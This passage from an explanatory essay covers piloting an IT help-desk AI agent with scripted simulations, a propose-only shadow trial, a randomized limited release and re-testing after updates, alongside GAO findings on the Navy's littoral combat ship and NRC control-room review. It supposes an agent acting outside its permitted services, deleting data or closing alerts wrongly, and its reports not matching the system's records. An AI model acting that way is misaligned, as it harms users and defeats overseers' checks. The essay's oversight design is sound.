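Next, the company puts real specialists into the simulation. It sets up a test copy of its systems, and a colleague plays the agent by following a script. Unlike the pilot in the Georgia Tech model, the specialists can forget things, misunderstand a message or ring a friend in another department.

One session might simulate a bad morning with twelve handovers, five alerts that the agent has closed wrongly and a payroll failure. The observer records how long each takeover lasts, how many of the five wrong alerts the specialists find, which tasks they postpone and whom they call for help. The plan assumed an hour and a half per takeover. If takeovers actually last two and a half hours, six a week will take 15 hours instead of nine, and the predicted saving will shrink by a third. The least experienced specialist should take part, because the agent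 could fail on anyone's shift.

The manager might decide beforehand to stop if the specialists fail to restore payroll before its deadline in any session. The manager would then change the handover, perhaps by having the agent list every step it has tried, and repeat the session. This takes little work while a colleague is still playing the agent from a script. The main weakness of these sessions is that people in a test expect something to go wrong. They will probably find more of the planted errors than they would in ordinary work, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

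### An agent with no power to act

The real agent can then run alongside the existing process. It receives live alerts and records what it would do, but has no permission to act. The specialists keep working as before and see its proposals only after making their own decisions, so the proposals can't influence them.

A trial in which the agent only proposes actions shows how it handles real cases without putting anyone's work at risk. Suppose it proposes 60 restarts a week and, over five weeks, none of them would have done harm. The manager can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its restarts are harmful, provided that later weeks resemble these. Even a rate just under 1% could mean about 31 harmful restarts a year.

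The manager can also count how often the agent would have handed a case to a person. The plan predicted six of these takeovers a week and a saving of 18 hours. The saving would fall to nine hours at 12 takeovers and to zero at 18. A sensible rule would be to stop the trial at 12 and find out why there were so many. Any proposal that would have deleted data or interrupted payroll should also stop the trial until the cause is fixed.

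But the trial can't show what the agent's actions would have led to. If the agent would have restarted a server at ten o'clock and the specialist waited until twenty past, everything that happened afterwards resulted from the specialist's decision. The trial also shows little about how carefully people will check an agent once they rely on it. And the specialists have to make the comparisons on top of all their old work, which takes more than nine hours a week for 280 alerts at two minutes each.

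### A limited release

In a limited release, the agent acts, but only where mistakes do little harm. The company could choose services that users can do without for a few minutes, randomly assign half of them to the agent and leave the other half to the specialists. Both halves then have the same staff and busy weeks, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing this month with last month.

The most useful single measure is total human effort per accepted result. Suppose each half produces 100 alerts a week.

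| | By hand | Agent, counting only the help desk's time | Agent, counting everyone's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 20 | 13 | 18 |
| Results | 100 accepted | 100 closed | 90 accepted |
| Minutes per result | 12.0 | 7.8 | 12.0 |

The help desk's own records show a saving of about a third, but the manager finds no saving after also counting the three hours the network team spends on the agent's tickets, the two hours users spend redoing lost work, and the ten of the closed alerts that come back.

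The manager also has to decide when to count a result as accepted. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that do office work, distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers it from work that stays open because later events may affect it. A restart belongs to the second kind because the service may fail again an hour later, so it makes sense to wait a few days before counting it as accepted. The evidence should also come from the system rather than from the agent's report. In one benchmark the survey describes, a text message counts as sent only if it appears in the phone's database.

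The manager should record the longest wait for an urgent alert as well as the average, because an average can hide long delays. The number, length and time of day of takeovers all matter, since six short ones in the afternoon are easier than two long ones at night. The specialists should also note what they do with any time they save, because other tasks tend to fill it. The company should not cut any posts during the trial, since it may then be unable to return to the old arrangement.

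The company should write down the stopping rules, and who can apply them, before the release begins, because a manager who has already announced the savings will find reasons to continue. Lost data, a missed payroll run or an action outside the agent's permitted services should stop the agent immediately. Other results take longer to judge. After six weeks, the company might refuse to expand the release if human effort per accepted result is no lower than when the work is done by hand, urgent alerts wait longer, or the network team has more work than it agreed to take.

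### A warship with a crew of 40

The US Navy's littoral combat ship shows what can happen when an organisation commits to a staffing prediction before testing it. The Navy wanted a small, fairly cheap warship for coastal waters. It counted on automation to reduce the crew's work, and on contractors and staff ashore to do much of the maintenance and administration. *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the planned core crew as 40. Another 15 to 20 sailors would operate the equipment for a particular mission, such as hunting mines, and a separate detachment would fly the helicopter. By comparison, a frigate had a crew of about 170.

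In 2012, internal Navy studies warned that a core crew of 40 could be overworked and exhausted. The Navy added ten people before the first ship of the class, USS *Freedom*, left for a ten-month deployment to Singapore in 2013, and it later made the increase permanent. The larger crew still slept only about six hours a day, below the Navy's standard of eight. Earlier studies had found that crews of 40 slept about the same amount.

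Even with 50 people, the core crew depended on help that was not in the plan. Sailors from the mission crew stood watches and maintained engines. They could do this because their crew had engineers for its motorboats, but the crew for hunting submarines would have no engineers. At least two contractors were also on board throughout, and members of the engineering department told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without them. The Navy was by then analysing the crew's workload, but it assumed that the core and mission crews worked separately, as planned, and so did not account for this help.

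The Navy originally intended to experiment with two prototypes but abandoned that plan early, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship and Frigate* (2016). By 2014, the Navy had committed to buying 24 of the ships. Making room for more than 50 core crew would have required significant design changes. The small crew was supposed to save money, but the best available estimates put the ship's annual cost close to or above that of ships with larger crews, such as frigates.

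This was one deployment, and breakdowns added to the crew's work. Navy officials expected that more reliable equipment on later ships would help, and they pointed out that sailors may choose free time over sleep. The plan relied on contractors and shore staff as well as machines, so the deployment isn't a clean test of automation. It does show how an organisation can overlook work that people quietly do for one another.

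The Navy had made similar mistakes on older ships. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) describes how the Navy began cutting crews in 2001, concluded in 2010 that the cuts had made ships less ready for service, and started restoring crew sizes. Higher maintenance costs offset the savings on personnel, although GAO could not separate the effect of smaller crews from other causes, such as longer deployments. The Navy's method for calculating crew sizes used an outdated standard working week and left out work in port. GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) cites a Navy study in which sailors worked up to 20 hours a week more than they were supposed to. After revising its method, the Navy raised the required crew of one class of destroyer by 32 people, or about 10%.

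### How regulators review a nuclear control room

Nuclear plants in the United States must go through a more gradual process. Federal rules require control rooms to reflect the state of the art in human factors. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) to review applications for new plants and changes to existing licences. The guide is not legally binding, but it sets out what the staff will accept. The twelve parts of its 2012 revision cover the work from early planning through the plant's operation.

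An applicant first studies experience at earlier plants. It then identifies the functions needed to achieve the plant's goals, allocates them to people and machines, and divides them into tasks. After that, it arranges the tasks into jobs and checks that each position's workload is acceptable. The tasks also determine which alarms, displays and controls the operators need, and what their procedures and training should cover. Next, the applicant tests the complete system under a sample of operating conditions and resolves the problems it finds. Later parts of the review cover whether the finished plant matches the design and how well people perform once it is running.

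The Navy worked in almost the opposite order with the littoral combat ship. It decided on a small crew first, then shaped its plans for training, maintenance and administration to fit. The NRC also expects applicants to consider emergencies, maintenance, tests and inspections as well as normal operation, so it would be harder for them to leave out a whole category of work, as the Navy did with work in port.

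A thorough procedure doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, and the guide doesn't show how often its reviews catch mistakes. The process is also far too slow and expensive for a help desk, but a help desk can follow the same order at little cost by working out the tasks before deciding how many people it needs. Unlike most companies, the NRC also has an outside body that can refuse permission to continue. A help desk could imitate this by letting someone outside the project, such as the head of payroll, apply the stopping rules.

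### When a test goes out of date

A trial tests one version of an agent with people at one stage of getting used to it. If the supplier updates the agent every six weeks and the limited release lasts twelve, the results combine data from two versions. The company can ask the supplier to keep the version fixed during the trial. If that isn't possible, the company should at least record which version handled each alert.

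Part of the test is easy to repeat. The help desk can keep 300 alerts from the period when the agent had no power to act, and run them through each new version. If the new version decides differently on 15 of them, a specialist has to read only those 15. This won't reveal mistakes on new kinds of alert. The human side of the trial is much harder to repeat, and its results can even get worse when the agent improves. If takeovers fall from six a week to three, each of the seven specialists gets one about every two weeks instead of nearly every week, and the rarer cases may take longer to resolve.

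People also change while the agent stays the same. The specialists may spend eight hours a week checking closed alerts in the first weeks, but only four by the third month, when they are familiar with the agent. They may have learned where mistakes are likely, or they may have stopped checking properly. The hours would be the same either way, but planting errors, as the benefits office could do with its official, would help distinguish the two. If the specialists found 18 of 20 planted errors in the first month and still find about 18 in the third, the saving is probably real, but not if they now find only nine.

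Other departments also adapt. The network team may learn that most of the agent's tickets are harmless and leave them until Friday, which lowers the team's recorded workload but delays the one important ticket.

The company therefore needs rules for when to test again. According to GAO, the Navy now has to update its crew calculations after a set time and when conditions change. A help desk could repeat the session with planted failures every six months, and whenever the agent gets a major update or new permissions, or when several experienced people leave.

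Some testing can be ongoing. The plan for the second agent already includes four hours a week of watching the systems by hand to keep the specialists in practice. At 12 minutes per alert, that covers about 20 alerts, which gives the manager an up-to-date figure to compare with the agent's. But if the specialists get slower at working by hand, the agent will look better without having improved, so the manager should also compare it with the original 12 minutes.
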